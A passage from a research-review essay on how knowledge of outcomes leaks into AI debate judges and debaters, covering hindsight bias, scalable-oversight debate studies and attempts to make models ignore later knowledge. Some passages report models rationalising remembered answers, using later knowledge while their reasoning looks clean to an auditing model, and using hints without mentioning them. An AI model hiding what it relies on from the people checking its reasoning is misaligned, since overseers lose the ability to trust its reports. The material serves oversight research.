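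There is some evidence of outcome bias in judgments of scientific work. Bradon, in *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, found that knowing the outcome influenced people's ratings of experimental designs more than any other factor did. The quality of an experimental design or an argument doesn't change once the outcome is known.

A judge who is asked what is true, and answers from memory, shows neither bias, though the answer still spoils the test.

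### Why it is hard to set an outcome aside

Fischhoff's main explanation is that when people learn an outcome, they immediately make sense of it by fitting it together with everything else they know about the case. They then read "sharp reverses" as the lessons that won the war, and find it harder to imagine another ending. If this is right, asking a judge to disregard the outcome comes too late, because the judge would also have to undo its effect on how they interpret every other fact.

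He also considers two other possibilities. People may reason backwards from the outcome, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never notices the wrong turnings. Or they may start by giving the actual outcome a probability of 100% and adjust downwards too little.

In the 2023 study *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur asked people to estimate values for a set of objects and later recall their estimates. People's recollections shifted towards the correct values when they learned those values, and also when they learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. In the second case, the shift went together with better estimates for new objects. This second result looks like evidence leakage in a person. A judge who had seen a modern map of earthquakes might overestimate how strong the case for continental drift looked in 1926, even without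 having heard who won the argument.

Motivation may add to the bias, because it is flattering to think one would have known all along. It probably doesn't explain the Gurkha experiment, since the students had no obvious stake in a war in Nepal 160 years earlier. It could matter more when a geologist judges geology's past mistakes.

### Warnings, alternatives and blinding

Warning judges about the bias is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't seem to help much. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have little effect, though changing how people think through the past might do more. Fischhoff's second experiment had already shown that a plain instruction achieves little. *Hindsight bias*, an encyclopedia entry on a rationality forum, says the same of jury instructions and recommends writing predictions down in advance, but such a summary is weak evidence.

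Real trials can't show how large the problem is in law. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) gives the example of Italian scientists and a former official sentenced to six years in prison in 2012 for failing to warn people before the L'Aquila earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. Hindsight bias may well have influenced the first verdict, but there is no comparison verdict from a court that heard the same evidence without knowing that the earthquake had happened.

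Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently is more promising. In Slovic and Fischhoff's study, this reduced the bias without removing it. But the exercise can backfire if it is too hard. Munnich and colleagues describe a study by Sanna and others that used the war with the Gurkhas. People who had to give two thoughts about an alternative outcome considered that outcome more likely, whereas those who had to give ten considered it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as evidence against it. Roese likewise concludes in *Twisted pair* (2004) that difficulty in thinking of alternatives can increase hindsight bias.

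Munnich and colleagues suggest that this remedy might explain why they found so little bias, because all their participants explained an alternative result before giving their ratings. They had no comparison group that skipped this step, so this remains a guess. Their design may also have hidden the bias because the participants who didn't know the result had to start by explaining why it might occur, and explaining a result can make people believe in it more.

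A debate always presents the judge with the case for the other answer, so it may itself reduce hindsight bias. The debater also spares the judge the effort of inventing objections, which might avoid the problem that Sanna's participants had. If judges know the outcome but try to ignore it, their scores would then contain more hindsight without a debate than with one, and the test would understate how much the debate helped. Consultancy may instead increase the bias, because a consultant who argues for the true answer explains a result that the judge already knows. In a study by Wong that Munnich and colleagues cite, such explanations made research findings seem more obvious, including false findings that were the opposite of the real ones. None of these studies used a debate, so the size of either effect is unknown.

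Using judges who don't know the outcome, called blinding, avoids hindsight bias. Fischhoff's experiments used the uninformed groups' judgments as the standard, which the informed groups failed to meet. He looked for events familiar enough for readers to discuss intelligently but obscure enough that they wouldn't know the outcome. The continental drift controversy isn't obscure enough, because almost any educated adult knows how it ended.

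### When a model reads the outcome in its prompt

Experimenters can test language models in the same way, by adding the outcome to the prompt for some questions and leaving it out for others. They can't make this comparison with knowledge the model learned in training, because they can't delete that knowledge as they can a sentence in a prompt.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes. Language models first estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what happened. In separate sessions, they learned that one outcome had occurred and had to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.

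Fischhoff's students gave the known outcome too high a probability under a similar instruction. The models, on average, gave it a slightly lower probability than they had without the information. This happened with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. After allowing for sampling error, the drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Jhang had planned to test for a rise, so the drop is a descriptive finding. The models may also have seen these public test items in training.

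The instruction lowered some models' estimates for the known outcome, by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 points for Gemini Flash at its higher setting. At the same setting, Gemini Flash's measured hindsight shift was about 4 points larger when it gave five weighted estimates instead of one. A judge model that overcorrects is no better for a debate test than one that undercorrects, because it may mark down a true answer that the evidence of the time supported.

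Other studies found clearer effects. Jhang and Nakayashiki both report that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found shifts consistent with hindsight when models saw complete clinical timelines. These timelines include the later course of the illness, so some of the shift may come from that information rather than from the final outcome. Nakayashiki also cites Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. The newer models in Jhang's experiment may handle a stated outcome better, but the tasks are too different to tell. Judgments of legal responsibility also leave more room for outcome bias than probability estimates do.

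Nakayashiki directly tested something close to outcome bias. A scripted agent chose the more reliable of two software tools, and that tool then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools before choosing a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The models varied a lot, and for five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect was small or absent.

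The effect was also much weaker when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model might reasonably have taken the failure as a sign that the tool was faulty. Adding a three-sentence instruction for the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% figure only to 7.5%.

This experiment is relevant to case files because a tester may ask a model to summarize them. A writer who knows the outcome can draw a lesson from it that misleads a reader, even one who has all the evidence. But the lesson misled the reader only when the reader also knew that the last run had failed. When the reader learned instead that the last run had succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool just 0.2% of the time. A summary written with hindsight might therefore do less harm to a judge who doesn't know the outcome.

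### Testing with human judges

A tester who wants human judges should start with disputes the judges are unlikely to know, and ask them only after the verdict whether they recognised the case, because asking beforehand could hint that it is famous. The judges should write down a probability before the debate and another after it, since the Nixon study suggests that they can't reliably recall the first one later.

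With an obscure dispute, the tester can also measure hindsight bias directly by copying Fischhoff's design. Before the same debate, the tester tells some judges the true outcome, some a false one and some nothing, then asks them all to judge the arguments as if they did not know the outcome. The uninformed judges' scores show how well people judge without hindsight, which a contaminated judge's scores can't. Comparing the other groups with them shows how far being told an outcome can move a verdict even after both sides have spoken. The tester would have to tell the misinformed judges the truth afterwards.

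The number of judges needed to detect hindsight bias depends heavily on which replication is right. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups needs about 44 judges in each group if d is 0.60, about 100 if it is 0.40, and nearly 1,100 if it is 0.12, as in the Brazilian study. A small test that finds no hindsight bias would therefore be weak evidence that its judges were free of it.

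Designers are harder to blind, since they need to know the outcome to score the verdict. They can still split the work: one person picks the dispute and keeps the outcome secret, while another, who has never heard of the dispute, chooses the documents and writes the summary. The second person will then judge relevance by how the arguments looked at the time, at least as far as the surviving documents allow.

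## Debates in which the judge may know the answer

Withholding a text is the easiest way to keep a judge uninformed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using science-fiction stories that only the two AI debaters could read. The stories came from a reading test called QuALITY. Each debate ran for three rounds, and a program marked each of the debaters' quotations as genuine or not.

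AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy, and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers, which is about what guessing would give. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% in the same three conditions.

The no-argument score was also a check on whether the judges remembered the stories. These come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so the models could have been trained on them. The model judge scored 48%, so it evidently didn't remember enough to answer. The human score of 60% is harder to interpret because it came from a separate batch of 24 questions, some of which may have been guessable. Still, the human judges seem to have relied on the debates. Khan and colleagues traced only 5% of their wrong verdicts after debates to mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs, and 67% to the correct debater's poor choice of evidence.

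Hiding the story from the judge conceals the answer because the tester controls the only text that contains it. Hiding the 1926 papers on continental drift would conceal the old arguments, but the judge may still know the outcome from other sources.

### When nothing is hidden

Debate has helped judges much less when they could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with and without this shared access across nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article. Debate beat unaided answering on those tasks for every judge except the weakest, but judges did best when they read the article themselves.

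Five other tasks were text questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and logic, with no article to hide from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, did better with debate than without it, but Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. Debate made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it was the judge. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but a consultant is wrong half of the time, so a judge may do worse after listening to one than after listening to nobody.

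Khan and colleagues had earlier seen the same result with GPT-4 as both judge and debaters. On nine of ten public tests, debate did worse than having the model answer alone. They attributed this to the judge's ability to use its own knowledge, when it has any that is relevant, and disregard the transcript. Kenton and colleagues also found a sign of this. The choice of debating model affected the verdicts more when the judge couldn't see the article than on tasks with no hidden article.

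The debaters' knowledge caused a different problem, because models arguing for a wrong answer often conceded or acknowledged the errors in their own case. Khan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards honesty, and they found concessions much harder to avoid on general-knowledge tests than on long stories, which offer plausible quotations for either side. A concession raises the judge's accuracy without any skill on the judge's part. In the 1926 debate, a model assigned to oppose continental drift might admit that the continents move, or argue half-heartedly, and even a judge who knew nothing about the subject would then get the answer right.

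Weakening the judge can make debate useful on problems the judge could otherwise solve alone. In an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems without help. Extra debate turns then improved its judgments. With the normal judge, preliminary runs had shown no benefit from letting the first debater reply to the second. But this method only works on problems that require reasoning, and a judge can recall the outcome of a historical controversy, such as the one over continental drift, without any.

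*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise account of when debate helps. In its version of debate, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

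Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If their account is right, though, debate does little to help a judge on a famous controversy, because the debaters have read the same textbooks as the judge and have no extra knowledge to pass on.

### Answering from memory and deferring otherwise

People who know some of the answers can also make an oversight method look better than it is. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while talking to an unreliable chat assistant. They did substantially better than people working alone, and better than the assistant alone. This looked like evidence that people could get good answers from a model they couldn't fully trust.

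In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations and suggested a less impressive explanation. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the assistant's answer when they didn't.

Suppose, for example, that a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 70%, and that the assistant is also right 70% of the time, with the same accuracy on the questions the person knows as on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the assistant on the rest, their joint accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. This is higher than either achieves alone, even though the person never evaluates an argument.

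The evidence that people deferred instead of using their own knowledge comes from 399 conversations about questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who ended up with the right answer took an average of 4.5 turns, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest among people who took no turns. Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on QuALITY, whose stories were too long to read in the time allowed. They think this is because people there had no knowledge of their own to use. The MMLU pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring, because it could also arise if people talk longer about harder questions.

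Recchia and colleagues then ran a small experiment with questions on which most people could barely do better than guessing. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could chat with it scored 69%. Those who also saw a short argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Bowman's advantage disappeared, as the deferring explanation predicts, but the questions and the model were also different.

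None of this tested a full debate, in which the judge can't simply defer because the two debaters disagree. But the judge can still answer from memory whenever possible and read the arguments only when memory fails. If it does, a retrospective test that mixes famous and obscure disputes would average the ability to recall answers with the ability to evaluate arguments, so the tester should report results for the two kinds of dispute separately.

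### Controversial claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges by their existing beliefs about COVID-19, recruiting 34 people with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical views. The judges decided whether specific claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using reference sources, and the judge could question them. The judges recorded an answer and their confidence before and after each debate.

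| Judges' prior belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, the same as for all judges together. The 15.2-point improvement given for mainstream judges in the paper's abstract is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate.

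Mainstream judges started only about two to four points ahead of sceptical ones. Agreeing with the scientific consensus in general evidently didn't help them much with particular claims, so "prior belief" in this experiment is a poor measure of whether a judge knew the answer.

The judges' reaction to bad advice also suggests that many of their right answers were guesses. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge began with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. The judge kept the right answer in only 39.5% of those sessions. A judge who remembered how the controversy ended should have been much harder to persuade.

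The 6.9-point gain is therefore probably not due to judges already knowing the answers. It shows that debaters who have absorbed the settled science, and have sources to cite, can pass some of it on to people who are unsure. It doesn't show that debate would have identified the truth early in 2020, before the consensus and most of the papers behind it existed. Rahman and colleagues also screened out claims whose truth was highly time-dependent. That was sensible for their purposes, but a retrospective test needs claims on which informed opinion changed.

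AI models also served as judges. After a debate, GPT-4o with no special instructions was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time, close to the human judges' 70.1%. GPT-4o did better when it played one of the human participants, using that person's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. It was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% if they didn't.

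The main text reports the AI judges' accuracy only after they had heard an argument. Without a score from before the debate, nobody can tell how much of the 78.5% came from the debate and how much from GPT-4o's existing knowledge. GPT-4o was judging debates between two copies of itself, so it presumably had the same knowledge as the debaters. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on climate claims, which raises the same question because the training data of a model trained on the modern internet includes the consensus on climate.

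### People and models judging the same claims

The clearest comparison of judges with and without prior knowledge is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each human judge saw only one debate, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the subject. The judges chose between the two statements before and after the debate.

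| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30% | 57.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people at all: their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

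The large proprietary models were 85% to 93% accurate before they read the debate. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little room for improvement. Most of the difference in accuracy between these models and people existed before the debate, so a tester who looked only at the scores after it would overestimate how much better the models are at judging debates.

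GPT-5.2 had little room to improve, which might hide a gain as large as the human one. If it remembered some answers and guessed the rest, it would have to remember about 70% of the answers to reach 84.85%. If the debate changed only the guesses, its gain of 5.55 points would amount to about 18 points on the questions it didn't know, compared with 16.3 points for people.

That explanation is incomplete, because some models got worse. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, lost almost 25 points and ended at about chance. The calculation for GPT-5.2, like the earlier arithmetic on judge leakage, assumes that debate can't change an answer the judge has memorized. Gemma's result suggests that a persuasive debater can sometimes get a weak judge to abandon a correct answer it had memorized. In a retrospective test, this would make debate look harmful specifically on the questions where the judge had leaked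 knowledge.

The human result needs some caution too. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges. They started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their score by 8.7 points on average, about half the actual gain. With so few judges, the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The comparison with consultancy supports debate only weakly, because the consultancy judges happened to start ten points higher.

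Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more like the human judges by including general beliefs in their instructions, true ones in half of the runs and false ones in the other half. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy before the debate fell to 52.27%, the average of 91.41% with a true belief and 13.13% with a false one. A judge who didn't know the answers would have been near 50% in both cases. After the debate the two accuracies were further apart, at 93.43% and 8.08%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved after the debate when it started with a false belief, from 3.54% to 20.2%.

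These models were instructed to hold an opinion, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this may have conflicted with another instruction, for the models to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons. The experiment can't show how a judge with no opinion and no knowledge would have behaved.

### Invented worlds

A judge cannot remember the outcome of a fictional dispute. In one informal experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, histories and unresolved problems. It also wrote 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had ultimately strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy relative to its rival's.

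Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge, either the same model or a much smaller one, saw only the arguments. In some runs, the judge could ask another model whether the description supported an assertion.

| Questions the judge could ask | Large judge picked the wrong answer | Small judge picked the wrong answer |
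|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges became less accurate when they could ask only a few fact-checking questions. Sometimes the judge asked about an essentially true claim by the honest debater, and the checker wrongly called it false because it included a detail the description didn't mention. In other cases the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took it as support for that debater's conclusion. With 20 questions, the large judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

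If a tester lets the judge check claims against a file of documents from 1926, a true statement about South American fossils might fail the check because the file happens to leave out the paper that supports it.

More oddly, the large judge was right 98% of the time with no fact-checking, about a world it knew nothing about. Honest arguments may be that much more convincing, or the judge may have learned to prefer the more specific answer. One model wrote both answers knowing which was true, and in the blockade example the correct answer contained precise figures while the wrong one was vague. The experimenter never had the judge choose between the two answers without a debate, as Khan and colleagues did, so the experiment can't rule out the second explanation. Inventing the facts prevents the judge from remembering the outcome, but the designer still knows it and can give it away.

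Invented cases also lose much of what makes a real controversy hard. The description of a fictional continent contains the facts that settle the question, so the debaters have those facts, just as Khan's debaters had read the story. In 1926, neither side of the debate over continental drift could have quoted the decisive evidence from the sea floor. Some of the evidence pointed the wrong way, and experts had spent careers on methods that made drift look unacceptable. An author could write a fictional science with misleading early evidence and a late discovery, but would then have to decide how often the experts turn out to be wrong, whereas real history provides at least a biased sample of how often they do.

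Invented cases are still useful for comparison. If a judge does much better on famous disputes than on invented ones of similar difficulty, memory is a likely explanation. However, it is hard to be sure that the difficulty is similar.

### Controls for a retrospective test

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have staged debates on now-settled controversies as if at a past date and measured how much knowledge of the outcome leaked, though a small or informal one would be easy to miss. In the nearest published work, debaters argued about COVID-19 claims and unfamiliar technologies from present knowledge. A tester would therefore have to assemble the controls from experiments designed for other purposes.

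The judge should first answer the question alone, without seeing the two positions. If the tester asks why similar fossils occur in Brazil and West Africa and the judge replies that the continents were once joined, the judge probably knows how the controversy ended. In another run, the judge should see the two positions, worded exactly as in the debate, but no arguments. A high score in this run may also come from memory, or it may mean that the wording or the choice of case reveals the answer.

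A further run should give the judge the case file and no debate. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test with their articles, and judges who read the article did better than judges with any form of AI assistance. If a judge does just as well with the 1926 documents alone, the debate has added nothing. Each of these runs should use a fresh session so that the model doesn't carry over its answer from an earlier run.

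These baselines can't separate memory from good judgment. A judge who favours drift after reading the 1926 file might have recognized the case or might have weighed the fossils correctly. The baselines also can't show what the debaters know, since the debaters take no part in them. Requiring debaters to support their factual claims with checked quotations from the case file would limit their use of hindsight, though they could still use it to choose the quotations.

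Throwing out every question that the judge answers correctly without help can make a worthless debate look useful. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60. It will get about 70 right, which leaves 30 questions that it guessed wrong. If the judge hears a worthless debate and guesses again, it will get about half of those right, and the tester will record a gain of about 50 percentage points. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of the judge's answers to select questions and a fresh set to measure its accuracy before the debate.

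Swapping the sides and the order of the debaters removes other distortions. Khan and colleagues had AI judges rule on each debate twice, once in each order, because many judges favoured a debater based on position in the transcript. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order changed and was still more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order of the answers was enough for measuring average accuracy. Two copies of the same model should also argue both sides, so that neither answer always has the better debater. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should then check the transcripts for concessions.

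A more direct test of memory is to favor the false answer, either by having a strong debater oppose drift and a weak one defend it, or by having a lone consultant argue against it. A judge who relies on the arguments should often get this wrong, as the mainstream judges did in the COVID-19 experiment. One who picks drift every time is probably not relying on the arguments. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the judge didn't know the right one, because Gemma's losses suggest that a weak judge may give up an answer it had known.

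A judge whose baseline accuracy is near 50% may be unsure of everything, or may be confidently right about half of the cases and confidently wrong about the rest. Measuring confidence before the debate helps to distinguish the two. Claude Sonnet 4 with its assigned beliefs was right about half of the time on average without being ignorant. In Carro's human experiments, judges who started with low confidence gained about four points more from the debates than confident judges did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but its direction fits the idea that debate mostly helps people who don't already have an answer.

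Human judges who give an answer and a confidence rating before a debate may then interpret the debate in favour of that answer. Using a separate group for the baseline avoids this but can't show which judges changed their minds. A tester with enough judges could combine the two methods by asking only half of them beforehand, then check whether the two halves reach different verdicts. The problem is smaller with model judges, because they can judge the debate in a new session that doesn't include the earlier answer. They still have what they learned in training, which may include the answer unless the judge is a time-locked model, trained only on text from before the as-of date.

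## Telling or training a model to ignore later knowledge

The simplest way to handle a judge or debater model trained on later knowledge is to tell it to ignore that knowledge, with a prompt such as "It is 15 November 1926. Use only what was known by this date." Researchers call this simulated ignorance. It takes only a short prompt and can be used with any model, so if it were reliable, testers could use today's strongest models on any old controversy. The tests so far cover forecasting and question answering, so we have to infer how well the method would work in debate.

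### Forecasting under a pretended date

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The paper gives the total as 477 questions in its abstract and 470 in its data section. The 201 old questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have learned the answers. The 276 new questions resolved after the latest cutoff, so in principle no model had learned the answers.

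Li and colleagues put the questions to each model in four ways. The model either gave a probability directly or reasoned step by step first, and it either received no date instruction or was told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions had resolved. If the instruction produced something like real ignorance, the models should have scored about as well on the old questions as on the new ones.

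With no date instruction, the models did much better on the old questions. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. If so, the outcome of the continental drift debate would be hard to suppress, since every modern geology textbook covers it.

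Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Their remaining gap in Brier score was 0.086 for direct answers, against 0.064 for the other six models, and 0.097 for step-by-step answers, against 0.067. Li and colleagues think the training taught these models to construct acceptable arguments for answers they already remember. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the reasoning models may just remember more. They include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other six include the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and an open model with only 20 billion parameters.

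### How much of the gap is leakage

The pretended date was 1 January 2023 for every question. A model that kept perfectly to that date would be forecasting at most about 16 months ahead on the old questions and at least two years ahead on the new ones. Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, so part of the gap could remain even if the model used no later knowledge.

Li and colleagues checked difficulty against human forecasters, who found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But those people made their forecasts in the first two weeks after each question opened, when they could read that week's news, rather than pretending it was January 2023.

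The comparison of old and new questions also reflects how recent the questions are, because on the new ones the models lacked both the answers and much of the news that led up to them.

A smaller comparison in the same paper avoids some of these problems. GPT-5.1 has a training cutoff of September 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2's is December 2024 or January 2025 (the paper gives both). On the same questions from late 2024, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136. Question difficulty and distance from the pretended date can't explain the gap, because both were the same for the two models. DeepSeek also doesn't seem to be the better forecaster in general, since it did slightly worse on later questions that neither model could have read about, at 0.23 against 0.21.

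However, DeepSeek also had three or four more months of news. For a question that opened in November 2024 and resolved at the end of December, DeepSeek may have learned the answer in training, or it may have learned only from October reports, which any forecaster could legitimately have used when the question opened. Li and colleagues reply that both models' training data ended one to three months from the events. But GPT-5.1's data ended before the events and DeepSeek's ended after, so the models could still differ in background knowledge.

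The instruction told both models to use nothing from after January 2023, so it ruled out the October 2024 news whether or not that news contained the answer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the instruction failed, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek recalled the outcomes, and the difference of 0.068 doesn't measure how much such recall helped. That figure may also understate the effect of everything the instruction failed to suppress, because GPT-5.1's training data included about 20 months of forbidden news too. The comparison covers only two models and comes without a margin of error.

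For a debate set in 1926, the most relevant finding is that the instruction to ignore later knowledge failed, because a model shouldn't use anything it knows about the 1960s in that debate. The 52% figure mixes leakage with recency and forecasting distance, so a tester shouldn't use it to correct a debate score.

### Reasoning that looks clean

Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning may miss leakage. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning on old questions for anything that people could only have known after the pretended date. GPT-4o found no such knowledge in 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces and 98.2% of the other models', yet the gap in the scores remained. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36 traces, so the audit seems to have been reasonably good at finding explicit violations.

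Some violations are easy to spot. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which hadn't happened by January. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer on whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024 is harder to judge. It described such ceasefires as rare within a year, gave 10–20% as a rough starting point, and ended at 4%. That estimate may reflect training data showing that the war went on, but plenty of people were that pessimistic in January 2023, and the reasoning doesn't show whether the model used later knowledge.

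So a later fact in the reasoning proves leakage, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't use later knowledge. Earlier work that Li and colleagues cite also found that reasoning models often use hints without mentioning them.

### Changing an answer without forgetting

The instruction works better when the question asks directly about the thing the model is supposed to ignore. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested three models with a pretended cutoff on three kinds of question:

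| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
| Semantic | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games by a year. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to recognize without being told that it should ignore the delay. Most evidence leakage in a debate also involves knowledge that the question doesn't mention. When a judge weighs matching fossils as of 1926, its later knowledge of the sea floor can still affect the verdict, even though the question isn't about the sea floor.

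These success rates are based on lenient criteria. On the factual and counterfactual questions, the model succeeded if the instruction changed its answer. On the semantic questions, it succeeded if its definition moved at all towards the older meaning, even if the new definition was still closer to the app than to the sound of a clock.

Wording the instruction differently can help. In Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, the model restates its cutoff in one sentence, lists relevant facts with their years in another, and then answers. On the counterfactual questions, under a stricter rule that required the correct answer, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% and a Llama model's from 39.0% to 58.6%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered both models' success rates, with GPT-4o's falling to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that free reasoning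 brings up facts from after the cutoff, which then lead the model back to its usual answer.

Success rates depend heavily on the experiment's set-up. With the same instruction and the looser scoring rule, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the counterfactual questions in Gao's experiment and 56.7% in Asai's. Asai's experiment kept only questions that every model could answer correctly when not told to pretend it was a different date.

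Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, asking whether each had ever occurred and setting the cutoff from zero to nine years before the event's year. The two recall sentences raised the Llama model's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%, but it still wrongly answered that about one event in ten had occurred. The correct answer was "no" whenever a cutoff applied, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

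Reasoning models did far better than others on Gao's counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of them, against about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. This is hard to reconcile with Li's finding that reasoning models had the larger gaps, but the two experiments may be measuring different abilities. A model can retain the fact that the Games took place in 2021, work out what someone in 2018 would have expected, and answer 2020. That passes Gao's test without any forgetting. Li's forecasting questions have no such period answer to work out, so the model has to produce its own probability, which retained knowledge can affect.

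A debate judge has to decide which side has the better case. A good model can recall what American geologists thought of continental drift in 1926, but recalling their opinions doesn't answer that question. A judge told that it is 1926 might even report those opinions as its verdict, imitating the geologists of the period without weighing their evidence.

### Not knowing when people knew

To ignore later knowledge, a model has to identify what was available on the as-of date. *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), tested one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on economic statistics. Governments publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it later. When asked for the first estimate, the model gave figures that were partly a blend of the first and revised estimates. On a typical day, it was also likely to treat at least some major statistics as already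 published when they weren't. Prompt changes that reduced the number of release dates the model placed too late increased the number it placed too early.

A debater could make the same kind of mistake about 1926. A model that dates ideas only roughly to "the 1920s" might mistakenly use Holmes's convection currents, which he didn't propose until 1927. It might also attribute to Wegener a tidier version of his argument found in later textbooks.

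Crane and colleagues then tested whether the model used future data after they had told it not to. They asked for growth in a given quarter and compared two quantities:

recall error = actual growth this quarter − the model's figure

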